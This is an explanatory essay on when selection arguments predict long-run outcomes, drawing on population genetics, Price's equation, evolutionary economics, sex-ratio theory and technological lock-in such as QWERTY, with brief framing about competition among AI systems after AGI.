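# When selection arguments predict long-run outcomes

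## What a selection argument claims and what it needs

A selection argument is an inference from "this type does better in competition" to "this type will prevail in the long run". For example, someone might argue that firms that reinvest their profits grow faster than firms that pay them out to their owners, so in the long run reinvesting firms will make up most of the economy, whether or not anybody planned it.

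Biologists reason this way about genes, political scientists about states, and economists about firms, as Armen Alchian did in 1950. The approach is appealing because the forecast does not depend on what anyone intends. People now make similar forecasts about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Such systems could run companies and armies and design their own successors. A computer can also copy software in minutes, whereas a human generation takes decades. Some writers therefore expect competition to select the values that prevail after AGI. Others expect the same technology to let whoever holds power fix values permanently. Nobody can settle this question by waiting, but we can ask when arguments of this form have worked elsewhere.

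For the argument about firms to work, firms must differ in how much they reinvest. A firm's policy must outlast its managers, and new firms must tend to adopt the policy of the firms they grew out of or imitated. Reinvesting must also lead to faster growth in the markets where these firms trade.

### Three conditions

These are versions of three general conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin drew out of Darwin's theory. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, argued that a population will evolve while they hold:

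- Variation: the members of the population differ from one another.
- Heredity: new members resemble their parents, or whatever else served as the original for the copy.
- Differential multiplication: different types survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment.

The list does not include genes. Lewontin pointed out that offspring could just as well resemble their parents because of culture. The list does not include scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still increase its share.

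Even bare molecules can meet the conditions. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA and made occasional mistakes. One variant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute. The variant's advantage depended on the chemical, so fitness, a type's expected rate of survival and multiplication, has to be defined for a stated environment.

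The process cannot start without heredity. If each new chief executive picks a payout policy at random, knowing which firms grew fast this year does not help predict next year's policies. According to Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the resemblance is close enough, given the other conditions, if parents and offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations.

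Godfrey-Smith also shows why "multiplication" has to mean a rate rather than a number of offspring. Suppose every individual of types A and B splits into two, but type A takes one day to split and type B takes two. Every individual leaves the same number of offspring, but type A still takes over because it grows by a factor of 2 each day and type B by a factor of about 1.41.

### How fast the better type takes over

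Suppose that a population contains only types A and B, that copying is perfect, and that each generation the number of As multiplies by a fixed factor W<sub>A</sub> and the number of Bs by W<sub>B</sub>. The odds of A are the number of As for every B. Each generation they multiply by the ratio of the two growth factors, so after t generations:

odds of A = starting odds × (W<sub>A</sub> / W<sub>B</sub>)<sup>t</sup>

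Taking logarithms gives the time that a given change needs, a result that LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* derives in full:

t = ln(final odds / starting odds) / ln(W<sub>A</sub> / W<sub>B</sub>)

Suppose A starts as 1 individual in 1,000 and ends as 999 in 1,000. Its odds rise from 1 to 999 up to 999 to 1, a factor of 998,001, which has a natural logarithm of 13.81. If A multiplies 1% faster than B, the divisor is ln 1.01, or 0.00995, and the takeover lasts about 1,390 generations. With a 10% advantage, the divisor is 0.0953 and the takeover lasts about 145 generations.

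Much of that time passes before an observer would notice anything. At a 1% advantage, A needs about 473 generations to get from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, then 442 to reach 9 in 10, and another 473 to reach 999 in 1,000. A rarer start lengthens the wait, but only logarithmically. In his lecture notes, Barton (2016) takes a type that starts at 1 in 100,000 with the same advantage, and his formula gives roughly 1,150 generations before it becomes common.

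A variant with a large advantage spreads quickly. LibreTexts describes a macaque infected with a relative of HIV. Researchers began treating the animal with an antiviral drug in week 12. A resistant mutant was undetectable in week 13, but it made up about 65% of the virus in the animal's blood by week 16 and all of it by week 20. If the mutant began as a single copy among 150,000 at the start of treatment, and the virus went through one generation a day, the formula implies that the mutant multiplied about 56% faster than the original strain.

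The formula leaves out drift and frequency dependence, either of which can change the result. Drift can wipe out the better type by chance while it is still rare. With frequency dependence, if a type's fitness falls as the type becomes common, both types may persist.

### Selection and faulty copying

The formula also assumes perfect copying. George Price, a former chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found an equation that does without this assumption. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to this:

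ΔE(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is any trait that can be expressed as a number, such as the share of profits that a firm reinvests, and ΔE(z) is the change in its average from one generation to the next. The symbol w is a parent's relative contribution to the next generation, scaled so that the average is 1, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The average changes for two reasons. Parents with more of the trait may multiply more than parents with less, which is the covariance term, and offspring may differ systematically from their parents, which is the second term. Gardner calls the first selection and the second transmission.

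The derivation starts with a parent that makes up a share q of its generation. Its offspring make up a share wq of the next generation, and their average trait value is z + Δz. Multiplying that share by that average and summing over all parents gives the new population average, E(wz) + E(wΔz). Subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Because w averages 1, the first two terms equal the covariance of w and z.

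The two terms cancel in a numerical example that Godfrey-Smith adapts from the philosopher Robert Brandon. Four people have a wealth of 2, four have 1.67 and four have 1.33. Two of the richest have two children each, two of the poorest have none, and everyone else has one. Richer people have more children on average, and richer parents have richer children. But four parents have a child one step poorer than themselves, so the next generation again has four people at each level of wealth. The selection term is +0.11 and the transmission term is −0.11.

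All three conditions hold in this example, yet the population does not change, so the conditions are not strictly sufficient. Lewontin later called them "necessary as well as sufficient", in a passage which the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes. Godfrey-Smith treats the example as a toy case that illustrates a real possibility, since inheritance can itself shift a trait in one direction.

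Price's equation follows from the definitions of its symbols, so it is true of any two generations and predicts nothing by itself. Gardner reports that its critic van Veelen and his colleagues have compared it to the footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that the equation does not forecast anything and defends it as a definition of selection. Even without making forecasts, the equation is useful for a selection argument, because anyone who forecasts the spread of a trait has to address both of its terms, and it is easy to argue for the first and forget the second.

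An experiment with AI agents illustrates this. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets of twenty agents that answered sums with five-digit numbers. The agents all used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, it left the market, and its replacement received a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

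In one of the markets, where a wrong answer cost the agent money, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. Selection may not explain the whole rise. When the researchers ran a version without money and removed agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That change was not statistically significant over ten runs, so it may be noise, or rewording may tend to produce more careful instructions regardless of which agents survive. The gap between 94% and 67% was significant, and it is safer evidence for selection than the whole rise.

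### Correlated traits

In another of the markets, Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for each token they wrote (a token is a word or a piece of one) and did not penalise wrong answers. Average token use fell from 309 to 160 per task, as one would expect, but accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, although the payment rule did not depend on accuracy.

The reason is that agents that write out their working use more tokens and get more sums right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82, and it was about as strong in the version without selection. A market that drives out wordy agents therefore also drives out accurate ones. Accuracy was a correlated trait here, meaning that it changes under selection only because it is correlated with another trait that selection acts on.

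In Price's equation, the covariance of w and z can be positive for any trait that accompanies success, including traits that contribute nothing to it. If reinvesting firms happen to be family firms, family ownership will spread along with reinvestment. So knowing which traits the winners share does not show which traits made them win. Knowing what a market rewards is also not enough to fully describe the agents that will end up in it.

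### Is "the fittest survive" an empty claim?

An old objection to all selection arguments is that if "the fittest" simply means those that survive, then "the fittest survive" means that the survivors survive. Opponents of Darwin's theory have long made this objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Pence and Ramsey call it the tautology problem, because fitness that consists of actual outcomes cannot explain those outcomes. A forecast that the most competitive firms will prevail is also empty if "most competitive" just means whichever firms prevail.

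In the late 1970s, the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty, and separately Brandon, proposed the best-known answer, which is that fitness is a propensity. An organism's fitness is its disposition to leave offspring in a given environment. This can be expressed as an expected number of offspring, which may differ from the number it actually leaves. Mills and Beatty compared this difference to the one between being soluble and dissolving. A fit animal may die childless, just as a lump of sugar is soluble even if it never gets wet. The claim that the fitter type will prevail then has content, because it can turn out false.

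The propensity reading removes the circularity but explains little. *Fitness as a Function* objects that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains dissolving and that "at best it points to an explanation". That seems right. Sugar dissolves because of its chemistry, and a type multiplies because of what its traits do for it in its surroundings.

In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Tautology 5a the issues*, Stephen Jay Gould held that certain traits are better designs for an environment by an engineer's standard, which someone could apply before seeing which organisms survive. For example, dark moths on dark bark are harder for birds to see, whether or not dark moths later become common. A direct measurement can serve the same purpose as the engineer's analysis, for instance when someone grows two strains of bacteria separately and times their growth.

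A fitness estimated from a population's history cannot explain that same history. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2025) estimates the advantage of a gene variant that lets adults digest milk. In the study's account, the variant's share among the Toda of South Asia rose from 7.8% to 61% in 125 generations, which means its odds rose about eighteenfold, or 2.4% a generation. If selection caused the rise, the 2.4% is a legitimate measurement, but it cannot explain why the variant spread among the Toda, because it was calculated from that spread. The explanation needs something else, such as the food value of milk to people who keep cattle. The figure could still be used to forecast what will happen in a different herding population.

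*Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober 2001) discusses one difficulty with defining fitness as expected offspring, which is that it is unclear why the count should stop after one generation. This matters for long-run forecasts because the type that multiplies fastest this year may not have the most descendants in a thousand years.

### Three predictions that people run together

The forecast "Competition will favour the ruthless, and that will be a disaster" combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. They concern which type will win, what that type will be like, and whether the result will be good for anyone.

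The odds formula takes each type's fitness as an input and predicts only which type wins. In both paying markets that Pilgrim and colleagues ran, profitable agents supplied the instructions for newcomers. A forecast that profitable agents would take over would have been correct in both, but it would not have predicted whether those agents got 94% of their sums right or 10%.

The formula depends only on the ratio of the growth factors, not on welfare. Suppose type A shrinks by 1% each generation and type B by 10%. The ratio is 0.99 to 0.90, which gives A a 10% advantage, so A goes from 1 in 1,000 to 999 in 1,000 in about 145 generations, as before. Over the same period, a population of a million falls to about 230.

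Lewontin describes real cases of this sort. Some gene variants in house mice get into more than half of a carrier's successful sperm, so they tend to spread even though a mouse with two copies dies or is sterile. When a variant that causes sterility spreads through a small population, every mouse may end up with two copies, and the population dies out. Lewontin also gives the example of tumours, whose cells multiply faster than normal cells and crowd them out, even though both depend on the same body.

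Biologists were slow to separate success from welfare. Gardner writes that in the first half of the twentieth century they commonly explained traits as being for the good of the species, often assuming that whatever helps an individual also helps its group and ultimately its species. By the middle of the century it was becoming clear that the interests of an individual and its group can conflict. They can also coincide, as in the market that fined agents for mistakes. Its customers would have received mostly correct answers because the fines made errors expensive for the agents.

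## The view that competition decides the outcome

On this view, someone who knows what an environment rewards can forecast what kind of competitor will come to fill it, without knowing what the competitors want or where they started. Economists stated this view especially clearly in the early 1950s, during a dispute about whether firms maximise profit. Textbooks assumed that they do, but when researchers asked businessmen how they set prices, they often described a rule of thumb based on the full costs of production rather than the textbook calculation.

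The economist Armen Alchian had his own reasons to doubt that managers could do that calculation. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces them to his work for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force. Aircraft makers used a standard formula to predict how much labour each additional plane would need. Alchian tested it on wartime production data and found an average error of 25% for a run of 1,000 planes.

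### Profit without foresight

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) began from this kind of uncertainty. A manager who chooses a plan is choosing a range of possible profits, and the ranges of different plans overlap. If one plan has a higher average profit and another has less risk of a large loss, the manager cannot decide between them just by following the instruction "maximise profits".

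Once the results are in, it is much clearer which firms made money. Firms that made a profit survive, and those that made a loss disappear. In Alchian's words, "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." A profitable firm survives whatever its motives, and whether its profit came from careful analysis, habit or luck.

Alchian illustrated how much can follow from selection alone by imagining thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that all the remaining traffic will soon be on it, even though none of the travellers knew where the petrol was. An onlooker might call the survivors wise. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, travellers stranded there can start again, and the traffic shifts to that road without anyone changing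 course.

The same reasoning gives predictions about policy. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells a survey that he has not changed his workforce. Firms that already used less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up using less labour, as the textbooks predict, even though no firm has adjusted. Alchian concluded that asking businessmen how they think could not settle whether the textbook predictions were right.

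Alchian believed that managers are less blind than the travellers. In the later part of his article, managers look at successful firms, work out what those firms have in common and copy it. Some copy badly and stumble on an improvement, which others then copy. Alchian treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, innovation as that of mutation, and positive profits as that of natural selection. He also gave luck a large role, and used a coin-tossing game to argue that even a century in business need not be evidence of skill.

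### The best available and the best possible

Alchian argued that a firm only has to beat its actual competitors to survive, just as the prize in a race goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". In his example of travellers on different roads, all of them would have stopped if none had happened to take the road with petrol. How common a practice becomes therefore depends on both the probability that somebody tries it and the probability that it survives once tried. Trial and error does not ensure that a firm finds the best practice. Alchian compared a firm that improves in small steps to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock and never reach the top of the mound.

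Stephen Enke, the colleague who had urged Alchian to write down his argument, made a stronger claim in 1951. He argued that if firms compete actively, only those that have completely or almost completely optimised will earn enough to survive in the long run. Economists could then, he said, make predictions about the whole industry "as if each and every firm knew how to secure maximum long-run profits" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007).

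A made-up industry shows why active competition has this effect. Three firms make the same part at costs of $10, $11 and $12, including the normal return that keeps investors from taking their money elsewhere. The part sells for $13, so at first all three prosper. The cheapest producer earns the most and expands, and its extra output pushes the price down. By the time the price reaches $10, the other two are losing money on every part they sell. Competition has raised the standard for survival from making some profit to matching the best producer. But if there is a way to make the part for $8 and nobody has tried it, the price stays at $10. Enke's conclusion requires somebody to find the $8 method, by luck or by skill.

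Milton Friedman used the argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. He held that firms behave as if they had solved the economist's equations, just as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) quotes his claim that the immediate cause of firms' behaviour could be "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". He argued that firms whose behaviour happens to match profit maximisation will gain resources and expand, while the others will shrink unless outsiders keep funding them.

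*Evolutionary Logics* treats Friedman's version as extreme and Alchian's as much milder. Alchian's argument supports predictions about the direction of change, such as that surviving firms will use less labour after a wage rise. Friedman needs to predict that firms will end up where a perfect calculator would have put them. Alchian had warned that an economist who expects this "may be pushing his luck too far".

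### A model in which profit maximisers take over

Sidney Winter, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on Friedman's claim, turned the verbal argument made by Alchian, Enke and Friedman into a model. He and Richard Nelson developed it further in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982).

Firms in the model pay for their operations out of retained earnings, so a firm that earns more can buy more inputs and produce more the next year. The model's result depends largely on two simplifications. Prices are fixed, so the policy that is most profitable today is still the most profitable when every firm has adopted it. All firms also have access to the same technology, so differences in earnings come from their decisions. One type of firm is therefore the fittest throughout, and its share of the industry's capital grows towards 100%.

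The odds formula from population genetics applies directly, with capital in place of numbers of individuals. Suppose profit maximisers earn 10% a year on their capital, their rivals earn 8%, and both reinvest everything. Each year the maximisers' odds multiply by 1.10/1.08, or about 1.0185. If they start with half of the industry's capital, they have 99% of it after about 250 years.

Owners of real firms do not reinvest everything. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, proved a more general result in which owners choose how much to take out. Survival then depends on the firm's return multiplied by the owner's discount factor, which is the weight the owner gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. An owner with a return of 10% and a discount factor of 0.95 scores 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045. A more patient owner with a return of 8% and a discount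 factor of 0.98 scores 1.08 × 0.98 = 1.058. If those figures persist, the less profitable firm comes to dominate the market. The profit maximiser is certain to win only against owners who are no more patient, and even then, changing prices can prevent the economy from settling at the textbook outcome.

Risk is another reason why the policy that is best for a firm's owners can differ from the one that keeps the firm alive longest. Blume and Easley's 2007 survey describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm maximises the expected value of the dividends paid to its owners. The firm never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, because its owners would rather have the money. Eventually a long enough run of losses uses up the reserve, and the firm goes bankrupt.

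### Heredity and weak competition

In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Winter asked what would have to be true for Friedman's conclusion to follow. He later recalled, in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), that in his simple models the conclusion depended on several key assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned.

Heredity is one of them. Friedman allowed a firm's behaviour to come from chance. But if firms picked a new policy at random each year, like the chief executives in the earlier example, a good policy could not spread.

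Edith Penrose, another economist, had criticised Alchian's biological comparison in 1952, and Levallois reports that she, Winter and later Geoffrey Hodgson all saw the lack of any hereditary material as a serious weakness. Alchian replied that his theory did not depend on the biology, which he had added because readers of a draft thought it would help. He was partly right, since firms do not need genes, and the travellers in his example do not even need descendants, because each of them stays on the same road. But something has to make a firm keep doing what earned it money. Routines can do this within a firm. Imitation can carry a practice from one firm to another, though less reliably, since imitators may copy a correlated trait instead of the one that produced the profit.

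The argument is also weaker when competition is weak. Enke was right to exclude isolated monopolies, since the only cement works in a region can waste a tenth of its revenue for decades and still make a profit. Several competing firms can also waste money and stay profitable if none of them is efficient. Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, studied firms that satisfice, meaning that they keep a rule as long as it works well enough. He proved that selection can still bring such an industry to the competitive outcome if some firms, the "innovating remnant" of the title, keep experimenting after the others have stopped. Without them, no firm would have a reason to change its rule once all were satisfied.

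Hodgson (1994) observed in *Optimisation and Evolution* that Friedman's essay remained much better known than Winter's critique. Winter's conditions are more useful to forecasters than Friedman's essay, because forecasters can check whether firms keep their policies and whether poor performers lose money. They can then measure how quickly real markets remove weaker firms.

### Why there are as many sons as daughters

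Selection arguments have had more exact successes in biology. In 1930 Ronald Fisher, the statistician and geneticist whose methods Alchian had studied, explained why so many species produce males and females in about equal numbers, including species in which most males never mate.

Every child has one father and one mother. Suppose that the next generation has M males and F females, and that together they produce C children. The males father C children between them and the females bear the same C children, so the average male has C/M and the average female has C/F. Now take a mother who raises k offspring, a fraction x of them sons. Her expected number of grandchildren is:

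G = k × [x × C/M + (1 − x) × C/F]

Raising x changes G at the rate kC × (1/M − 1/F). If males are scarce, the rate is positive and mothers who tend to have sons get more grandchildren, so sons become more common as long as that tendency is heritable. If females are scarce, the rate is negative and daughters become more common. The rate is zero only when M equals F.

For example, if 20 males and 80 females produce 160 children, sons average 8 children each and daughters average 2. A mother of five sons can expect 40 grandchildren, and a mother of five daughters can expect 10.

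Fisher stated the result in terms of the resources parents put into their offspring. If a son takes more resources to raise than a daughter, a mother can raise fewer of them, and the sex ratio balances when sons and daughters receive equal total resources. If a son takes twice as much, there should be two daughters for every son. Deaths after parental care ends make no difference. If half of all grown sons die before breeding, the survivors have twice as many children each, so the average over all sons is the same.

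The derivation does not imply that equal numbers of males and females are good for the species. In elephant seals, a few males father most of the pups, so a population with far fewer males could grow faster. Such a population does not evolve because any mother who had sons in it would have unusually many grandchildren.

The equal sex ratio is imperfect evidence for selection because Fisher already knew the ratio when he set out to explain it. In mammals, it also follows from how sex is determined, since about half of sperm carry an X chromosome and half a Y. A better test needs animals that can vary the ratio and a case in which the theory predicts something other than half.

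In 1967 William Hamilton explained why some wasps produce mostly daughters. A female wasp can choose the sex of each egg, because fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons. In some species that lay their eggs in other insects, the sons mate with the females that hatch beside them, and only the mated daughters fly away. If only one mother lays in a host, her extra sons would only compete with their brothers. With 20 eggs, ten sons and ten daughters give her ten departing daughters, while one son and nineteen daughters give her nineteen.

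Hamilton worked out the ratio for any number n of mothers who lay in the same place. Let the other mothers produce a fraction r of sons and let one mother produce x. She gains from her own daughters, in proportion to 1 − x, and from all the daughters that her sons fertilise:

x / [x + (n − 1)r] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − r)]

The ratio is stable when no mother gains by departing from it. Setting the slope of the total to zero at x = r gives r = (n − 1)/2n. The predicted share of sons is 25% for two mothers, 40% for five and 45% for ten, and it approaches Fisher's 50% as the number of mothers grows. For a lone mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise their sisters. Adjusting for how wasps inherit their genes lowers the figures a little, to 21% for two mothers.

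Hamilton listed insects and mites that mate in this way and have a large excess of females. In later experiments with *Nasonia*, a wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae, females produced few sons when they laid alone and more when they laid in groups. This is much stronger evidence than the equal sex ratio, because the theory predicts how the same species will behave in different circumstances.

### A mammal described in advance

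In the 1970s, the entomologist Richard Alexander made a different sort of prediction. Ants, termites and some bees are eusocial, meaning they live in colonies with a queen and sterile workers. Alexander thought parental care was an important step towards this way of life. His critics replied that birds and mammals also care for their young, but nobody knew of a eusocial species of either. Alexander responded by working out what a eusocial vertebrate would be like if one had evolved.

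Stanton Braude recounts Alexander's reasoning in *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality* (National Center for Science Education, 1997). Alexander started from termites that live inside logs and reasoned that the nest had to be safe, expandable and close to plentiful food. Few logs could hold a colony of vertebrates, so the animal would live underground, which suggested a mammal, specifically a rodent. It would eat large roots and tubers, because scattered food favours animals that forage alone. Plants store water in such roots where wet and dry seasons alternate, and only hard clay would keep digging predators out. The main predator would be something like a snake, which can enter a burrow but can be stopped by one or a few defenders. These conditions pointed to the open woodland or scrub of Africa.

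Alexander presented the description in lectures at seven universities in 1975 and 1976. At the last one Braude lists, in Flagstaff, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him it was a "perfect description" of the naked mole-rat. Jennifer Jarvis had studied the animal's ecology and physiology, but nobody knew how its colonies were organised. Later observations confirmed that the species is eusocial and that the rest of the description fits.

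Several of the twelve parts of the description follow from living underground, so they are not twelve independent successes. The prediction was also conditional, because many burrowing rodents are not eusocial and Alexander could not have deduced that a eusocial one had to exist. Still, he named a kind of animal, its food and its habitat, and the animal that fit was later found to be eusocial, as he expected.

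Fisher, Hamilton and Alexander all reasoned from problems that stay the same for a very long time. Every seal has always had one father, and a wasp's sons have competed with their brothers for many generations. Each of the three could work out which trait would lead to more descendants without first checking which trait was common, so observation could have proved them wrong. Selection also had heritable differences to act on. A firm's market, by contrast, may change completely within its founder's lifetime, and its best policy may change with it.

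### Convergent evolution

These predictions take a species and its circumstances as given. Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, makes a bolder claim about the history of life as a whole. He argues that organisms have only a limited number of good ways to survive, and that evolution arrives at them repeatedly from different starting points. Accidents may decide which lineage reaches one first, but they have little effect on what eventually appears. On this argument, something with roughly human intelligence was likely to evolve sooner or later.

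His evidence is convergence, in which lineages independently evolve similar traits. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) reviews some of the best cases. At least 49 animal lineages have evolved organs that detect light. Biologists sort these organs into six types, from simple eyespots to camera eyes like ours, and each type has evolved independently at least five times. Dolphins, many fish and the extinct ichthyosaurs all have the same streamlined shape. Australia's marsupials include counterparts of the wolf, the anteater, the flying squirrel and ten other kinds of placental mammal.

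A streamlined body is close to an engineering solution, because water resists every fast swimmer in the same way. The biologist George McGhee confidently predicted that any large, fast swimmer in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa would look much like a porpoise or a shark. Like Alexander's, this forecast is conditional and does not require anything to be swimming there.

The catalogue of convergences is weaker evidence for Conway Morris's larger claim. Orgogozo points out that biologists usually pick out a striking resemblance first and then look for a shared environment that would explain it. This method leaves out lineages that faced the same conditions but evolved differently. Many animals of snowy country are white, apparently for camouflage, but the snow flea, a tiny springtail that lives on the surface of snow, is dark, perhaps because it has no predators there and gains from absorbing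 sunlight. Most habitats also contain many different species, which suggests that a single environment allows many solutions.

Some of the most important steps in evolution have no repetitions to count. Animal cells get most of their energy from mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell, apparently only once. If that merger was a rare accident, everything that depended on it was too, including all 49 lineages with light-detecting organs.

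## The view that early events decide the outcome

Stephen Jay Gould and Conway Morris drew opposite lessons from the history of life. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding that history about 600 million years and letting it run again. He expected completely different animals to evolve.

Many kinds of animal body existed in the Cambrian period, but only a few have descendants today. Gould found no obvious superiority in the ones that lasted, so he compared mass extinctions to lotteries. In a passage that Orgogozo quotes, he called past and present organisms "workable, but basically fortuitous, survivals among a much larger set". One survivor was *Pikaia*, a small swimmer that Gould saw as an early relative of the vertebrates. If it had died out, there might have been no fish, birds or people. The surviving body plans then changed little, so an early accident could have lasting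 effects.

Gould's failure to find any superiority is weak evidence for a lottery, because fossils do not show how well an animal resisted disease or cared for its eggs. His thesis is also compatible with much of Conway Morris's evidence, since a replay might produce eyes and streamlined swimmers but no vertebrates. Orgogozo therefore prefers to ask which features of a replay we could predict, rather than whether everything would turn out the same. Nobody can rerun the whole history of life, but biologists have rerun evolution in small populations of microbes.

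In the 1980s, economists reached a similar conclusion about technologies, and they specified exactly how an early accident could have a lasting effect.

### Increasing returns

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined an island that gets its first cars all at about the same time. No law sets which side of the road to use, and drivers have no preference. At first they drive on both sides. Once one side gets far enough ahead, the remaining drivers join it for safety. A small chance event, such as a dog running into the road, may decide which side that is.

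Driving on the left has increasing returns, which means it becomes more attractive as more people do it. Many technologies do too. Engineers improve a machine as they gain experience with it, and a telephone becomes more useful as more people own one.

Arthur, an economist at Stanford, turned the idea into a model and published its best-known version in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time. Adopters choose whichever technology gives them the higher return at that moment, and they keep it. Each new adopter is equally likely to be an R-type, who naturally prefers A, or an S-type, who naturally prefers B, regardless of who came before.

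Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical version. An R-type adopter gets 10 from technology A and 8 from technology B, and an S-type gets 8 from A and 10 from B. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to the payoff from that technology.

At the start, everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B goes up by one when an R-type arrives and down by one when an S-type does. Suppose 50 people have A and 30 have B. The next S-type would get 8 + 5 = 13 from A and 10 + 3 = 13 from B. If one more person adopts A, S-types will prefer A too. Everyone who arrives after that picks A, which widens its lead further, so the market is locked in. The market locks in to B instead if B gets more than 20 ahead.

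A lead that depends on coin tosses is certain to reach 21 in one direction or the other, after an average of 441 (21 × 21) adopters. Someone who knows every payoff in advance can therefore predict that one technology will take the whole market, but has only an even chance of guessing which.

The result is different if a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as builders run out of good dam sites. Adopters then switch to whichever technology is behind, so neither gets far ahead and each ends up with about half the market, regardless of who arrived first. Arthur calls such a process ergodic, meaning that early events don't affect its long-run outcome, as they do in a path-dependent process.

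### How the better technology can lose

In the version above, neither technology is better overall. Suppose instead that R-types get 12 from A and 8 from B, while S-types get 9 from A and 10 from B. A is better on average, by 10.5 to 9. S-types will switch to A once it leads by 11, but R-types will switch to B only once it leads by 41.

Because the coin tosses are fair, the lead's expected value when the market locks in equals its starting value, 0. If p is A's chance of winning, the lead ends at +11 with probability p and at −41 with probability 1 − p. So 11p = 41(1 − p), which gives p = 41/52, or 79%, and the worse technology takes over about one time in five.

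The better technology can also lose without any bad luck. In another of Arthur's examples, which Puffert reproduces, all adopters are alike, and B starts out worse than A but improves faster:

| Earlier adopters of the technology | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first adopter compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and picks A. The next compares 10.1 with 4 and does the same. Nobody picks B, so B never improves. A hundred adopters of A get 1,495 in total, whereas a hundred adopters of B would have got 1,885.

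This example assumes that nobody owns either technology and that nobody looks ahead. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that in real markets, some people own technologies and plan ahead. Someone who owned B and knew how good it would become could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later.

If the payoffs in the table are in dollars, B's owner has to offer the first adopter a discount of $6, the next $5.70, and so on down to nothing after 20 adopters, for a total of $63. Later adopters would pay extra for B, and the owner could recover the whole sum by the 41st adopter. An owner with foresight can therefore prevent a bad outcome by spending $63 on discounts at the start, but if the owner waits until 50 people have adopted A, the same campaign costs $207.

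Puffert replies that foresight is usually missing. The owner of a new technology may not know that it will improve faster than its rival, and by the time this is clear, the rival may be far ahead.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985) used it in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* to argue that economists cannot explain some features of the modern economy without knowing the history of those features.

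Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its letters sat on metal bars that struck the paper from underneath, where the typist could not see them. When a typist hit two keys in quick succession, the bars could jam, and the machine would keep printing the same letter until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent about six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacturing, and its mechanics finished the layout.

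QWERTY took time to become dominant. David estimates that there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Other inventors were building typewriters that could not jam in this way, some without typebars. Two of these machines used an "Ideal" keyboard with the letters DHIATENSOR in the main row, which can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving quickly towards QWERTY, while the original reason for the layout was disappearing.

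David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers first adapted to QWERTY. A typist's skill was useful only on a machine with the same layout, so each QWERTY machine in an office gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY, and each QWERTY typist gave offices more reason to buy QWERTY machines. Typists could not easily learn a second layout, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. David concluded that competition had led the industry to settle too early on "the wrong system".

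David's evidence that QWERTY was the wrong choice came from a rival layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, designed for speed and patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that a typist who switched to Dvorak's layout would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work.

### Was the rival keyboard better?

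Liebowitz and Margolis reexamined this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. As they recount in *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996), several national libraries and archives failed to produce the Navy study before they found a copy held by a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont.

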